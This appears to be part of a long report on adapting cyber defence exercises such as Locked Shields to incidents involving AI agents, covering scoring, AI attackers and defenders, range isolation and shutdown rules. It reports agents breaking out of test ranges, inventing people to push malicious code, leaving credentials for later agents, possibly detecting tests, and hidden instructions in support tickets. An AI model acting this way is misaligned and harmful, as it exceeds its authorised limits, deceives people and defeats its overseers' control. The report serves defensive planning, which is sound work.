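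Even so, the agents would find only the weaknesses that somebody in exercise control had thought of, and only as fast as that person could write messages. At Hugging Face, hundreds of agents were trying things at once and sharing what worked with each other.

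## Locked Shields and how a live attacker drives an exercise

In Locked Shields, NATO's annual live-fire exercise, attackers in Tallinn break into working machines, so nobody has to write messages telling players what the intruders did. If a defender blocks one way in, the attackers can look for another straight away, whereas Cyber Storm's attack can change only as fast as exercise control can rewrite it. But Locked Shields is also a competition, and the need to rank the teams fairly restricts the attackers in other ways.

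### The range and the teams

The scenario concerns Berylia, a fictional island country in the North Atlantic, and its hostile neighbour, Crimsonia. Each Blue Team plays a rapid reaction team sent to help Berylia and defends its own copy of the same national network. *Learning from Cybersecurity Exercises* (Ottis, 2024) traces the series back to a 2008 exercise between Estonia and Sweden and describes the cyber range it now uses. Most of the range consists of virtual machines, but some parts of the power, water, air defence and 5G systems are physical devices. The organisers and the Red Team gather in Tallinn, while the Blue Teams usually log in from their own countries.

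In 2018, each of the 22 teams looked after a copy of the network with 140 machines, which provided 1,425 services that the organisers monitored (Pihelgas, 2019, *Design and Implementation of an Availability Scoring System for Cyber Defence Exercises*). In 2026, CCDCOE added an election system.

Three more teams run the event. The Green Team builds and maintains the range. The Yellow Team follows the overall situation and grades the Blue Teams' reports. The White Team controls the exercise and does much of the scoring. It also includes a user simulation team, whose members use the Blue Teams' systems as ordinary staff would and open a support ticket when something doesn't work.

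### Three days in April

Teams start preparing long before the attacks. NATO's own team began working with its Norwegian and Icelandic partners in September 2025, according to *NATO teams up with Norway and Iceland* (2026) by NCIA, the agency that led the team. In late March, 16 teams took part in an official preliminary run, and a joint team from the University of Tartu and the Estonian Defence League won it (University of Tartu, 2026). The main exercise ran from 21 to 23 April.

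Those dates fit the schedule in *Trends and challenges for balanced scoring in cybersecurity exercises* (Mäses, Maennel and Brilingaitė, 2022), a study by three of the exercise's organisers. Blue Teams get one day to explore their network, then face two days of attacks, with two phases each day. *Evaluating Blue Team TTPs Against Cyber Threats* (Tammsoo, 2026), a master's thesis on the 2024 exercise, describes how four teams prepared. One spent the familiarisation period listing weaknesses, and two others wrote detailed plans for the first 30 minutes of play. At least in 2018, the organisers left the first half-hour free of attacks and scoring so that teams could patch their machines.

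The Red Team then attacks web applications, networks and individual users' computers. To attack a user, it might ask the user simulation team to open a malicious file, which the team does because the scenario assumes the user has been tricked. The attackers usually try to steal or alter data first, and try to knock services offline only in the final stages. Meanwhile, other members of each Blue Team write situation reports, examine digital evidence, and answer legal and media injects.

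The 16 teams in 2026 had more than 4,000 participants in total. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026) gives a figure of almost 5,000 people, which includes organisers and industry partners.

CCDCOE also gives a figure of about 8,000 attacks over the two days, but it published this on the day the exercise began, so the figure is an estimate and not a count. It hardly changes from year to year. The Stack (2022) reported 8,000 attacks on 24 teams in 2022, Ottis gives about 8,000 on 18 teams in 2024, and SecurityWeek's *From 60 to 4,000* (2025) gives more than 8,000 on 17 teams in 2025. If the 2026 figure is a total for all 16 teams, each team faced about 500 attacks, or roughly one every two minutes over two eight-hour days. What counts as an "attack" may vary widely, since a CCDCOE representative told Rozouvan that the exercise ranges from simple defacement to the kind of advanced campaign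 that nations may face.

### What the scores reward

Technical tasks usually account for 65–75% of the points, and other tasks, such as legal work and reporting, account for the rest. Blue Teams earn points for keeping services running and lose points when the Red Team's attacks succeed. Automated programs check whether each service is available, and the user simulation team checks whether people can use it.

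Mäses and colleagues explain that the organisers weight uptime at least as heavily as defence against attacks, because otherwise teams could protect their systems by taking them offline. The rules also forbid disconnecting systems from the network, but a team can get much the same effect by blocking nearly all traffic. Since the Red Team leaves its attacks on availability until late in the exercise, most lost uptime comes from the Blue Teams' own overprotective measures.

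Pihelgas gives the formula that the organisers used in 2018. If a service is worth W points and works for a fraction U of the exercise, the team earns W × W^(U − 1) points. For a service worth 1,000 points, this gives:

| Uptime | Time down in 16 hours of play | Points earned |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 1,000 |
| 99% | About 10 minutes | 933 |
| 95% | 48 minutes | 708 |
| 90% | 1 hour 36 minutes | 501 |
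| 50% | 8 hours | 32 |

Suppose a team sees signs of an attack on Berylia's tax website, which is worth 1,000 points. The team can block all outside traffic while it fixes the flaw, or keep the site running and hope to fix it before the attack succeeds. Suppose also that the team would lose 800 points if the attack succeeded.

If the fix takes 1 hour 36 minutes, a team that blocks traffic loses 499 points, so blocking is worthwhile only if the team thinks the attack would otherwise have more than a 62% chance of succeeding. If the fix takes ten minutes, the team loses about 67 points, and a chance of just over 8% is enough. A team that can repair systems quickly can therefore justify isolating them on much weaker evidence.

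Under this formula, once a service has been down for eight hours, another ten minutes loses the team only about two points, so it has little reason to hurry. In 2021, the organisers replaced the formula with an S-shaped curve, on the theory that users tolerate a short outage, then quickly lose patience, and finally stop caring. This should reduce the penalty for brief isolation, but teams still gain little by restoring a service that has been down for most of the exercise.

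Some teams have tried to trick the scoring system by putting up dummy services or static copies of websites. The organisers made the scoring server harder to recognise by changing its network addresses every five to ten minutes. They also wrote checks that imitate a customer by logging in, buying something and confirming that the shop has saved the order. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face were also trying to fool an automated scorer, so anyone who scores an AI exercise should expect this problem.

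The organisers redesigned the scoring again in 2025. CCDCOE's *Locked Shields 2025 Showcased Nations' Commitment to Defending Cyberspace* (2025) describes the new system as "rewarding collaboration and resilience", but gives no weights or rules, so our example might have a different result under this system.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Opportunities and Challenges of Military Cyber Exercises*, Smeets and Achberger explain that early editions of Locked Shields gave extra points for cooperation between teams, but the organisers struggled to measure it meaningfully and to reconcile it with the competition. It may be easier to reward teams for meeting specific obligations to each other. By 2022, for example, Blue Teams had to open connections to neighbouring teams for power distribution, and a program can check whether a connection works.

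### How far the Red Team can adapt

According to Ottis, the Red Team follows a campaign plan with timed objectives, but can use any type of attack. The planners therefore set the attackers' goals and timing, but not their methods. If a Blue Team fixes a flaw that an attacker planned to use to deface a government website, the attacker can look for another flaw. But the attacker presumably can't abandon the website and attack a badly defended power station instead.

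Even this limited freedom changes how people defend. A member of one 2024 team told Tammsoo that if the Red Team knows 20 ways to take over an application, patching 19 of them is effectively the same as patching none. So the team focused on isolating its web applications from everything else. The attackers never got beyond the applications, though they could still deface them and leak data. Patching 19 of the 20 flaws would probably have worked against a fixed script that used one particular flaw.

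The Red Team needs a plan because the organisers rank the Blue Teams. Every Blue Team starts with an identical network, but the scores would mean little if the attackers spent most of their time on whichever team looked weakest. Even with a plan, Mäses and colleagues concede that "treating all teams equally is impossible", because some attackers can carry out more sophisticated attacks than others. Workshops before the exercise help even out their skills and synchronise the attacks. Automated tools carry out some attacks, which makes those attacks easier to compare, while people carry out the complex ones.

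Skilled attackers have been hard to find in the past. Kasak (2024) lists lessons from the 2013 exercise, including the need for a better-trained Red Team and more experts in attacking network infrastructure. The organisers were also unsure how to simulate attacks that use flaws known only to the attacker.

An exercise for a single AI developer wouldn't need a ranking, so its Red Team could choose its own targets, as OpenAI's agents did when they went to Hugging Face. This would make it harder to compare the developer's performance with another company's, or with its own a year earlier. I think that would be a good trade for an exercise meant to find weaknesses, though a regulator that wanted comparable results might disagree.

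### Lawyers and press officers under the same clock

Cowan (2019) reported that the 2019 exercise focused partly on improving understanding between technical experts and strategic decision-makers. Blue Teams now include people who advise on international law, deal with the press and social media, and practise national-level decision-making, all while the attacks continue. A team leader may have to report on the damage to the country's infrastructure while colleagues are still trying to restore it.

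Mäses and colleagues consider taking no points off when a leader submits such a report five or ten minutes late, because that delay could be reasonable in a real crisis. They also consider taking points off reports that arrive much too early, since decision-makers can't rely on outdated information.

Political and technical tasks run on the same schedule, but they don't always affect each other. Writing legal and media tasks about the same fictional war is easier than making them depend on what happens on each team's network. That dependence could also be unfair, because a team that defended its network well might have no crisis to explain to the press and would lose the chance to earn those points.

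Reporting links technical and non-technical staff more closely, because the Yellow Team checks reports against the evidence. In 2024, one team automatically assigned a member of its reporting group to each incident, and that person questioned the technical staff to check the details. Another team finished in the top three but told Tammsoo that communication between its technical and non-technical staff needed improvement.

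An AI exercise should link the two more tightly than Locked Shields does. To practise handling the risk of a misleading first statement like OpenAI's in July, players would have to write a first statement using only what their own responders had found, then deal with new evidence that undermined it.

### What the results reveal about defenders

Tammsoo interviewed seven members of four Blue Teams about nine months after the 2024 exercise and compared their answers with the official scores. In the table, "services" adds together the scores for availability and usability, and "attacks" adds together the penalties for all three kinds of Red Team attack.

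| Team | Members | Services | Attacks | Law | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (winner) | 205 | 26,834 | −4,658 | 14,478 | 63,053 |
| J | 285 | 25,386 | −4,291 | 12,158 | 62,527 |
| H | 240 | 23,319 | −9,610 | 14,505 | 55,069 |
| F | 118 | 25,488 | −6,361 | 9,511 | 54,003 |
| Average of all 18 | – | 24,087 | −8,938 | 12,226 | 54,246 |

Teams P and J were above average both at keeping services running and at resisting attacks, while Team H was below average at both. This small group therefore shows no sign that better security meant worse service.

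Mäses and colleagues give the opposite impression by comparing three teams with almost equal totals. The team that was best at containing attacks had the worst uptime. But we should expect something like this when we compare teams with equal totals, because a team that is ahead in one category has to be behind in another.

Individual defences can still hurt service. Team P lost usability points because its web filter blocked too many connections, and Team H's security settings prevented remote access to some machines. Thorough preparation may explain why some teams do well at both defence and service. Teams P and J rated themselves as the best prepared of the four, and both had held full-team rehearsals. Team J still lost points in the first phase because, after a miscommunication, nobody ran one of its protective scripts.

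Decision-making also caused delays. Some members of Team F were reluctant to act alone and passed decisions to more experienced colleagues, who became a bottleneck. Team H gave people 5 to 15 minutes to solve a problem before they had to escalate it. That rule seems sensible, though Team H's results provide little evidence for it.

The final ranking is a poor measure of cyber defence alone. Team F finished 9,050 points behind Team P, and more than half of the gap came from legal tasks. Dan Ungureanu, the exercise director, told SecurityWeek that high scores don't directly represent a country's readiness, because teams change their membership and goals each year.

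Four teams are too few to show why some did better than others, and people may have misremembered what happened nine months earlier. CCDCOE tried a survey in 2025, but according to Tammsoo the response rate was very low. *Improving and Measuring Learning at Cyber Defence Exercises*, an earlier thesis that measured learning at two exercises, also describes the evidence on what participants learn as often anecdotal. Researchers therefore know much more about how Locked Shields teams score than about whether the exercise makes participants better at their jobs.

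### Using live fire for AI agent incidents

Continuous attack is the most useful feature of Locked Shields to copy. Defenders have to repair one system while attackers work on another, and sometimes they have to regain control of a machine. In 2024, Team J did this because one of its members still had a session open on the computer. Team P lost a machine, used a backup to restore its application on another, and redirected the traffic there.

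The scoring would also be worth adapting. An AI developer that stops its agents loses research time or interrupts a paid service. If organisers scored those losses alongside the harm the agents did, they could identify players who stopped the agents too late and those who stopped everything at the first false alarm.

However, Blue Teams know when the attack will start, so they can plan their first half-hour in advance. OpenAI had no such warning, and its agents had been misbehaving for weeks before it opened a security incident. Smeets and Achberger make a similar criticism of military cyber exercises in general, which rarely last more than a few days, while real intruders may install a backdoor and leave it unused for months. Organisers could compromise the range before the players arrive, or spread a quieter attack over several weeks. The second option would be more realistic, but few companies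 would lend their best staff for that long.

Blue Teams also know that there is an attacker, so when they find an unfamiliar administrator account, they have good reason to assume that the Red Team created it. OpenAI's on-call staff had no such certainty in June, and they advised against stopping a test whose agents were scanning the internal network. An AI exercise could give some groups of players no attacker, only simulated users who do strange but harmless things. That would be unfair in a competition, but it would show how often players raise false alarms.

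The largest difference is that Blue Teams, like the players in most cyber exercises, have no control over the attacker, and the rules forbid them to attack it. Locked Shields is therefore a reasonable rehearsal for a company in Hugging Face's position, but a poor one for a company in OpenAI's.

Organisers could fix this by adding a team that runs the servers the Red Team operates from and can shut them down. They would also have to leave time for play after the shutdown order, whereas in Locked Shields the attacks end on schedule at the close of the second day.

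## AI agents as attackers and defenders in exercises

Most of the attackers in Locked Shields are people, and the organisers have had trouble finding enough skilled ones. An AI agent could do the job instead, and players in an AI exercise are preparing to face one. As of late 2026, models can hack well enough to make this practical. Whether using an agent improves the exercise depends on what the players are practising, and the organisers also have to make sure it attacks nobody outside the exercise.

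### AI attackers on cyber ranges

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests how far models can get into simulated networks without human help. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI has since built harder simulated networks, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models have solved the hardest one.

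Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security firm, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design (Zorz, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). Nobody planted a way in, and each model started without passwords on a machine that could reach the network. It then had to take administrative control of the research systems. The table combines Zorz's times and costs with run counts from EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

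| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 (a fault stopped a twelfth) | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on the cyber range took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, yet was one of the two models involved in the break-in at Hugging Face. A model that can't solve the range can therefore still be a danger to real companies.

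Several conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the cyber safeguards that come with the public versions. The range's machines ran automated protection, but no person or AI was there to respond to an intruder. Some Windows protections were off because they worked badly on the simulated machines. A configuration mistake also let the models reach protected internal services without first taking over the machines at the network's edge. But AISI thinks bigger budgets or a human helper could improve on these results.

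The extra access probably matters least for an exercise, since organisers often give attackers a foothold anyway, as Locked Shields does through its simulated users. The lack of defenders matters much more, because an intruder with 15 hours on an undefended network can be slow and noisy without being stopped.

Locked Shields has about 16 hours of attacks. Even without defenders, a median GPT-6.2 Astra run would barely fit in that time, and a median GPT-6 Astra run would take longer. At the median price, running a separate GPT-6.2 Astra attacker against each of the 16 Blue Teams would cost only about $2,700 in computing. The organisers would probably need OpenAI's agreement to switch off the model's safeguards.

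Human-directed AI agents have also faced active defenders. In April 2026, a Red Team of seven security veterans attacked the teams in the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, and at least three of the veterans used AI agents. The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times, describes an agent that detected new software on a defender's machine, broke in and passed the password to other agents while its operator was buying lunch. Another agent installed malicious software on its own operator's computer to learn what the software did, which the operator called "the worst idea I have ever heard".

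### AI defenders

Researchers who take part in Locked Shields have been working towards a fully automated Blue Team since 2021. *Next Steps in Cyber Blue Team Automation* (Dijk, Melella and colleagues, 2025) describes the design. Sensors collect network traffic, event logs and users' support tickets, and a database combines them. An AI engine interprets the data, and control logic determines when to act. The system can then change a firewall rule, restart a machine or answer a ticket by itself.

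Dijk and colleagues expect language models to help most with support tickets, reports, misconfigurations and combining data from different sources. They worry about models inventing things, which is more serious in a fully automated team because nobody is there to notice. They also mention that an attacker might manipulate a model into issuing harmful commands. If an AI defender turns support tickets into commands, a Red Team able to submit a ticket could hide instructions in it. An exercise could safely test whether the defender obeys them.

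The practical work is more modest so far. The joint AI Research Team includes CCDCOE, the Netherlands Defence Academy and armasuisse, the Swiss defence procurement agency. Pihelgas, a team member for several years, wrote about its work after Locked Shields' preliminary run in March 2026, in which the Blue Teams faced about 6,000 attacks. The team has explored using agents to sort alerts, add context and pick out the incidents most likely to interrupt services, while people still make the decisions.

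In one of the team's experiments, several machines had the same vulnerability, and the agent on each machine found it separately, at a slightly different stage. If the agents had shared what they knew, as OpenAI's escaped agents did, the later ones could have found it much sooner.

Commercial suppliers are more confident. Alias Robotics' *Military-Grade Sovereign AI* claims that the company's agents, under human oversight, helped a Locked Shields team recover a fully compromised cloud environment in 14 minutes. This is advertising, and a single recovery time means little without a comparison time for people doing the same job.

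Blue Teams made up entirely of AI agents have competed against students. *When the Swarm Met the Swarm* (qweary, 2026), a Red Team member's account, reports that two Anthropic research fellows entered a team of 30–40 Claude agents in a regional contest in March 2026, with the same network and injects as the students. At the national competition a month later, an Anthropic team of up to 32 agents competed against student teams of eight and finished seventh out of 11.

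The Anthropic team's seventh place is hard to compare with the students' results because the teams faced different attackers. Two veterans who relied heavily on AI attacked the Anthropic team, while the rest of the Red Team attacked the students. The result is also eight months old, and models have become much better at attacking since then. Defence may have improved less. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports an NCSC official's warning that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. One likely reason, which the scoring at Locked Shields illustrates, is that an attacker loses little when an agent breaks something by accident, but a defender whose agent blocks the tax website loses points for every minute the site is down.

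### What an AI attacker adds

The main benefit of using an AI agent as the attacker is that nobody has to think of the attack beforehand, whereas Cyber Storm's planners do. On Zero Energy, the models found routes that AISI hadn't planned. An organiser could build a plausible network, give an agent a goal and find out along with the players where the network is weak.

An AI attacker can also do many things at once. Several agents can share what they steal, as agents at the collegiate competition did with a password. Facing them would give players practice against the kind of group that attacked Hugging Face. One person could supervise a handful of agents.

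Companies would benefit from this practice even if no developer ever lost control of an agent again. In November, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). These attackers exploit familiar weaknesses, and many use cheap open models. An exercise for an ordinary company could therefore use a much weaker model than GPT-6.2 Astra and still be realistic.

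### What organisers lose

An AI attacker behaves differently from run to run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took almost three times as long as its fastest, with the same goal on the same network. In a ranked competition, a team could lose because it faced a faster run. Scripted exercises avoid this problem. Human attackers vary too, but organisers can repeat AI runs more easily. Dijk and colleagues want a range where automated attackers and defenders can face each other many times a year, since Locked Shields takes place only once. An average over 20 AI runs would be fairer than a single attack by a person, although human defenders can't play the same scenario 20 times without learning it.

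Results may also be harder to explain to players when the attacker is an AI agent. After an exercise, a human attacker can tell the defenders which of their decisions caused trouble and which made no difference. A median GPT-6.2 Astra run used 73.1 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, which is too many for anyone to read before an afternoon debrief. The agent could write a summary, but evaluators would have to check it. Booz Allen, an American consulting firm, had a sensible rule when it tested models against a defended network. It scored what it could prove from the network's logs and ignored what the models claimed to have done, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*.

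One compromise is to have an AI plan the attack and people carry it out. *AEGIS* (2026) describes a system that receives full access to an exercise network and works out attack paths, which cuts planning from months to days. A Red Team can then choose a path, rehearse it and explain it afterwards. This approach loses much of the speed and surprise of a live AI attacker, but it would suit an exercise that has to be fair to many teams.

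The most serious loss is that an agent told to attack is following instructions, so the exercise doesn't reproduce an agent acting without them. This hardly matters to players in the victim's position, who see the same stolen credentials and strange accounts either way. But the operator's staff have to notice when an agent doing legitimate work has gone beyond its task, and they can't practise this if everybody knows that its task is to break in.

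Organisers who give an agent ordinary work and wait for it to misbehave might wait a long time. When AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in July 2026, the model went outside the limits of the test in nine of 43 runs. At that rate, organisers would need ten independent runs for a 90% chance of seeing it happen at least once. Mythos 5 was solving a hacking challenge, and an agent doing office work might stray less often.

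A more reliable method would be to secretly instruct the agent to exceed its task while the players believe it is doing normal work. But a developer's staff would normally be able to read the agent's reasoning, where the instruction might well appear. Organisers would have to edit those records during the exercise or have a person write them. For the operator's side of the exercise, a person playing the agent may be better than a real agent, even though the person would be much slower.

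Organisers should also be careful about treating an agent's good behaviour in an exercise as evidence that it is safe. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in follow-up tests, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. Better training may explain the improvement, or the models may have detected that they were being tested. An exercise with a fictional company and an unusually tidy network would be fairly easy to identify as a test.

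### Keeping agents inside the range

A human Red Team member who comes across a real company's login page will normally realise that it isn't part of the exercise, but AI agents have repeatedly carried on. In the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI reached real systems during security tests. Martin reported in a September article that most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials.

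Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access. However, the test environment was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a company that ran the tests with it, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

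An organiser can't rely on the supplier's assurance that a cyber range is isolated. Someone who did not build the range should try to reach the outside world from every part of it, and again after each change. The organiser and the supplier should also agree in writing who is responsible for the range's connection to the outside world. Telling the agent that everything is simulated is no substitute for these checks and may make things worse, because an agent that believes this has less reason to hold back when it meets something real.

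AISI, SpecterOps and the NCSC all worked on the Zero Energy range, yet it still had the configuration error that gave the models extra access. The error opened a path within the simulated network, so it did no harm outside it. Organisers should assume that capable agents will find similar errors at the outer boundary too.

In its own incident in July, AISI had deliberately given agents internet access so that they could download tools and work as a human attacker would. Its *Incident Report*, published in August, found that agents had acted against real people and organisations in ten of 122 runs. One agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to vouch for it. A maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

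OpenAI notes that the task listed which networks the agents could attack and named some that were off limits, but didn't explain what they could do on the internet. Willison found the outcome "entirely unsurprising" given that the agents had internet access and the safeguards were off. AISI admits that it had accepted this risk with earlier models and was too slow to reconsider as the models improved. Exercise organisers have less reason to accept it, because they can install most tools on the range before the exercise starts.

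The agents' unsanctioned actions took place between 25 and 28 July, but AISI's monitoring did not raise an alert until the morning of the 28th. Staff then stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour. AISI's general security monitoring was not designed to watch the test as it ran, and AISI is now adding live monitoring that can block actions outside the permitted limits. An exercise needs the same kind of monitoring, with someone on duty who can stop the agent without asking exercise control.

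AISI also found that faulty instructions led some agents to believe they couldn't solve the task within the rules. It suspects that near-impossible tasks encourage agents to break limits, although some did so even when they had what they needed. AISI now checks that each task has a solution. This is harder in an exercise, because good defenders may remove every solution, leaving the agent in a situation that seems to make it more likely to break limits. The agent's instructions should therefore let it report that it is stuck and stop, and organisers should count that as a win for the players.

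Agents can also affect later runs. One of AISI's agents left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. Organisers should reset the range completely between sessions, keep real credentials off it, and record which machines had outside connections. Anthropic's first review covered about 141,000 test transcripts but missed a group that also had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found a fourth break-in, dating from January, in that group. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts for more and found none as serious.

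A better-behaved model would reduce the danger, but organisers shouldn't depend on its good behaviour. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra stays within its authorised limits better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* cites independent tests in which Astra still exceeded its limits.

If an agent escaped during an exercise, the players might be slow to realise. They expect agents to behave strangely, so they could easily mistake a real alert for an inject, much as OpenAI's staff mistook suspicious scanning for part of a hacking test. The people monitoring the boundary should therefore not be players, and they should have contact details for the internet provider, the model's developer and the police before the exercise starts.

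## Deciding at machine speed and shutting agents down

On 19 July, OpenAI's responders took about five and a half hours to begin stopping their runs. When AISI's monitoring raised its alert on 28 July, staff stopped every run within an hour. How much the extra hours matter depends on what the agents can do during them, and the way many exercises handle time makes this hard to see.

### The exercise clock

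The exercise clock is the relation between scenario time and real time. In a real-time exercise such as Locked Shields, an hour of the scenario takes an hour, so a slow phone call delays the response as much as it would in a real incident.

Organisers can also compress time. If they squeeze a three-day incident into three hours, each minute in the room uses up 24 minutes of the scenario. This is convenient when little is happening, but people still work at normal speed. A ten-minute call to a cloud provider would take four hours of scenario time, so the players would look much slower than they are.

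The scenario in a tabletop exercise often jumps forward several hours between turns. The players then learn all at once what the attacker did in those hours, when it is too late to interrupt.

Suppose each round covers four simulated hours, and the facilitator announces that an agent has taken over one server. The players spend 20 minutes agreeing to cut the server off. The facilitator can then say that the order worked at once, or that the agent spent the four hours spreading. Either way, the result does not depend on how quickly the players decided, because a team that would really have acted in ten minutes submits the same order at the same point as one that would have waited three hours for the chief executive.

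Organisers can partly fix this with a stack of cards, each describing the network half an hour after the previous one. The facilitator turns one over every ten minutes, whether or not the players have finished talking. Players still get only a third of the time they would have in a real incident, but they can see the situation getting worse and can stop it partway through.

The attacker's pace is harder to choose. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that in an isolated Booz Allen laboratory, AI models went from a compromised network perimeter to an industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. On AISI's hardened Zero Energy range, the median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours. These were very different tasks, so organisers should base the pace on the network in their own scenario.

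An exercise that ran a 16-minute attack in real time would be a good test of automatic defences and on-call staff. But the attack would be over before most companies could assemble a crisis team, so executives would have no chance to stop it.

### A simple model of delay

Response time has three parts. Detection is the time until somebody recognises the problem, decision is the time until somebody with authority orders a response, and execution is the time until the response takes effect. If the number of compromised systems doubles every d minutes, then after t minutes it is

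N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/d)

where N₀ is the number at the start. The table uses invented figures, with one compromised system at the start and a doubling time of 30 minutes.

| Case | Detection | Decision | Execution | Total | Systems compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executives must approve | 60 min | 150 min | 30 min | 4 hours | 256 |
| Same, with faster monitoring | 30 min | 150 min | 30 min | 3.5 hours | 128 |
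| On-call engineer may decide | 60 min | 30 min | 30 min | 2 hours | 16 |
| Everything is fast | 10 min | 5 min | 15 min | 30 min | 2 |

Saving half an hour in any part of the response halves the damage. Decision time is often the cheapest part to cut, because giving an engineer permission to act costs much less than building a better monitoring system.

The results depend heavily on the doubling time. If it were two hours, a four-hour delay would leave four compromised systems instead of 256. Nobody will know the doubling time at the start of a real incident, so organisers should play the same scenario at several speeds.

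The model also shows why responders try to stop an intrusion from spreading before they clean it up. Suppose they can clean one machine every ten minutes, and the number of machines the attacker controls would otherwise double every 30 minutes. The responders can keep up only if the attacker controls about four machines or fewer. Left alone, an attacker who starts with one machine passes that limit in little more than an hour. After that, the attacker gains machines faster than the responders can clean them, unless somebody blocks the spread.

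Real growth slows when the attacker runs out of machines that are easy to reach. The number of machines is also a crude measure of harm, since one server full of passwords may matter more than 200 ordinary laptops.

A larger problem is that a real incident can combine fast actions with weeks in which nobody recognises what is happening. OpenAI's agents sent their first unsanctioned message 54 days before the company opened its first security incident. The agents clearly weren't doubling the number of compromised systems every 30 minutes throughout that period, because the formula would then give more systems than there are atoms in the universe. Faster decisions would have achieved little while nobody knew that a decision was needed.

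An exercise therefore needs a slow phase and a fast one. In the slow phase, organisers could send one ambiguous message every day or two for a fortnight to people doing their normal jobs. This would take each person only a few minutes. The fast phase could run in real time for half a day, starting at an hour the players don't know in advance.

The slow phase should affect the fast one. If somebody connects the warnings in the first week, the agents should start the fast phase with fewer stolen passwords. Evaluators should report the two phases separately, because a team could take 12 days to notice the problem and then 20 minutes to stop it, and an average would hide both results.

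### What speed changes

On 30 November 2026, CISA published an alert about attackers who use AI agents to automate stages of an attack. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) names ARTEX, HexStrike and three other tools. The agency had responded to many incidents involving such tools at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations.

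According to CISA, the tools let attackers work faster, target more organisations and try more kinds of routes into each one. The tools don't change the attackers' methods or the weaknesses they exploit, so exercise organisers can keep many of their old scenarios and shorten the timelines. A phishing scenario from 2022 would still be useful if the events of its first day happened within an hour and the attackers tried several other ways in at the same time.

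The increase in targets matters too, because many organisations depend on the same outside experts. One readiness question from SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, is whether a company has run a tabletop exercise with at least two serious incidents in the same week. The exercise's organisers could also tell the company that its usual incident response firm can't send anyone until Thursday.

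I would treat CISA's statement about methods as a description of the attacks it has seen, not as a limit on what agents can do. On the Zero Energy range, stronger models found routes that its designers hadn't planned. An exercise meant to stay useful for two years should probably include at least one weakness that none of the defenders know about.

The alert also concerns agents that attackers direct, so some of its advice suits victims better than AI developers. For example, CISA recommends watching for sudden bursts of activity. A burst at night would be suspicious at an accountancy firm but may be routine at an AI laboratory running thousands of agents.

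### Approving actions in advance

CISA also advises organisations to designate people who can take "preapproved and tested containment actions" during an incident. Managers approve these actions beforehand, so nobody has to ask permission while the attack continues. Louis Eichenbaum of the security company ColorTokens made the same point to Zurier (2026) in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*. Eichenbaum's advice, taken from an FBI programme called Countershift, was to decide who has the authority to act and then give them the means to do it.

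Responders also need to know what they can safely turn off. Harry Thomas of Frenos, another security company, told Zurier that the person who receives an alert at 2 a.m. at a small water utility may have to work out what they can disconnect without interrupting the water supply. An instruction to "take necessary steps" would leave that person to work out what is safe to disconnect, which is the hardest part of the decision.

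A useful rule gives a trigger, an action and the person who may take it. It should also put a price on a false alarm, so that whoever signs the rule has accepted that price. An AI developer's rules might look like this invented set:

| Trigger | Action | Who may take it | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent tries to reach an address outside its permitted list | Block the connection | Automatic | One failed request |
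| Nobody can explain a severe alert within 30 minutes | Pause the test and cut its network connection | On-call engineer | Half a day of testing |
| An agent has administrator access that nobody gave it | Pause all internal use of that model | Duty security lead | A day or more of research |
| Somebody finds a copy of the model's weights outside the company | Stop the model everywhere, including for customers | A named executive or deputy | Serious losses for customers |

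Similarly, NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers in their October 2026 guidance to write a control policy that sets out responses to defined scenarios, and to build the means to enforce it automatically. They also want developers to have ways to rapidly block, contain or terminate agents.

AI companies already plan some measures in tiers. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes companies' "frontier safety policies", which combine pre-release tests for dangerous capabilities with safety measures planned in advance. But the on-call engineer needs a rule based on what the model is currently doing, which pre-release tests don't show.

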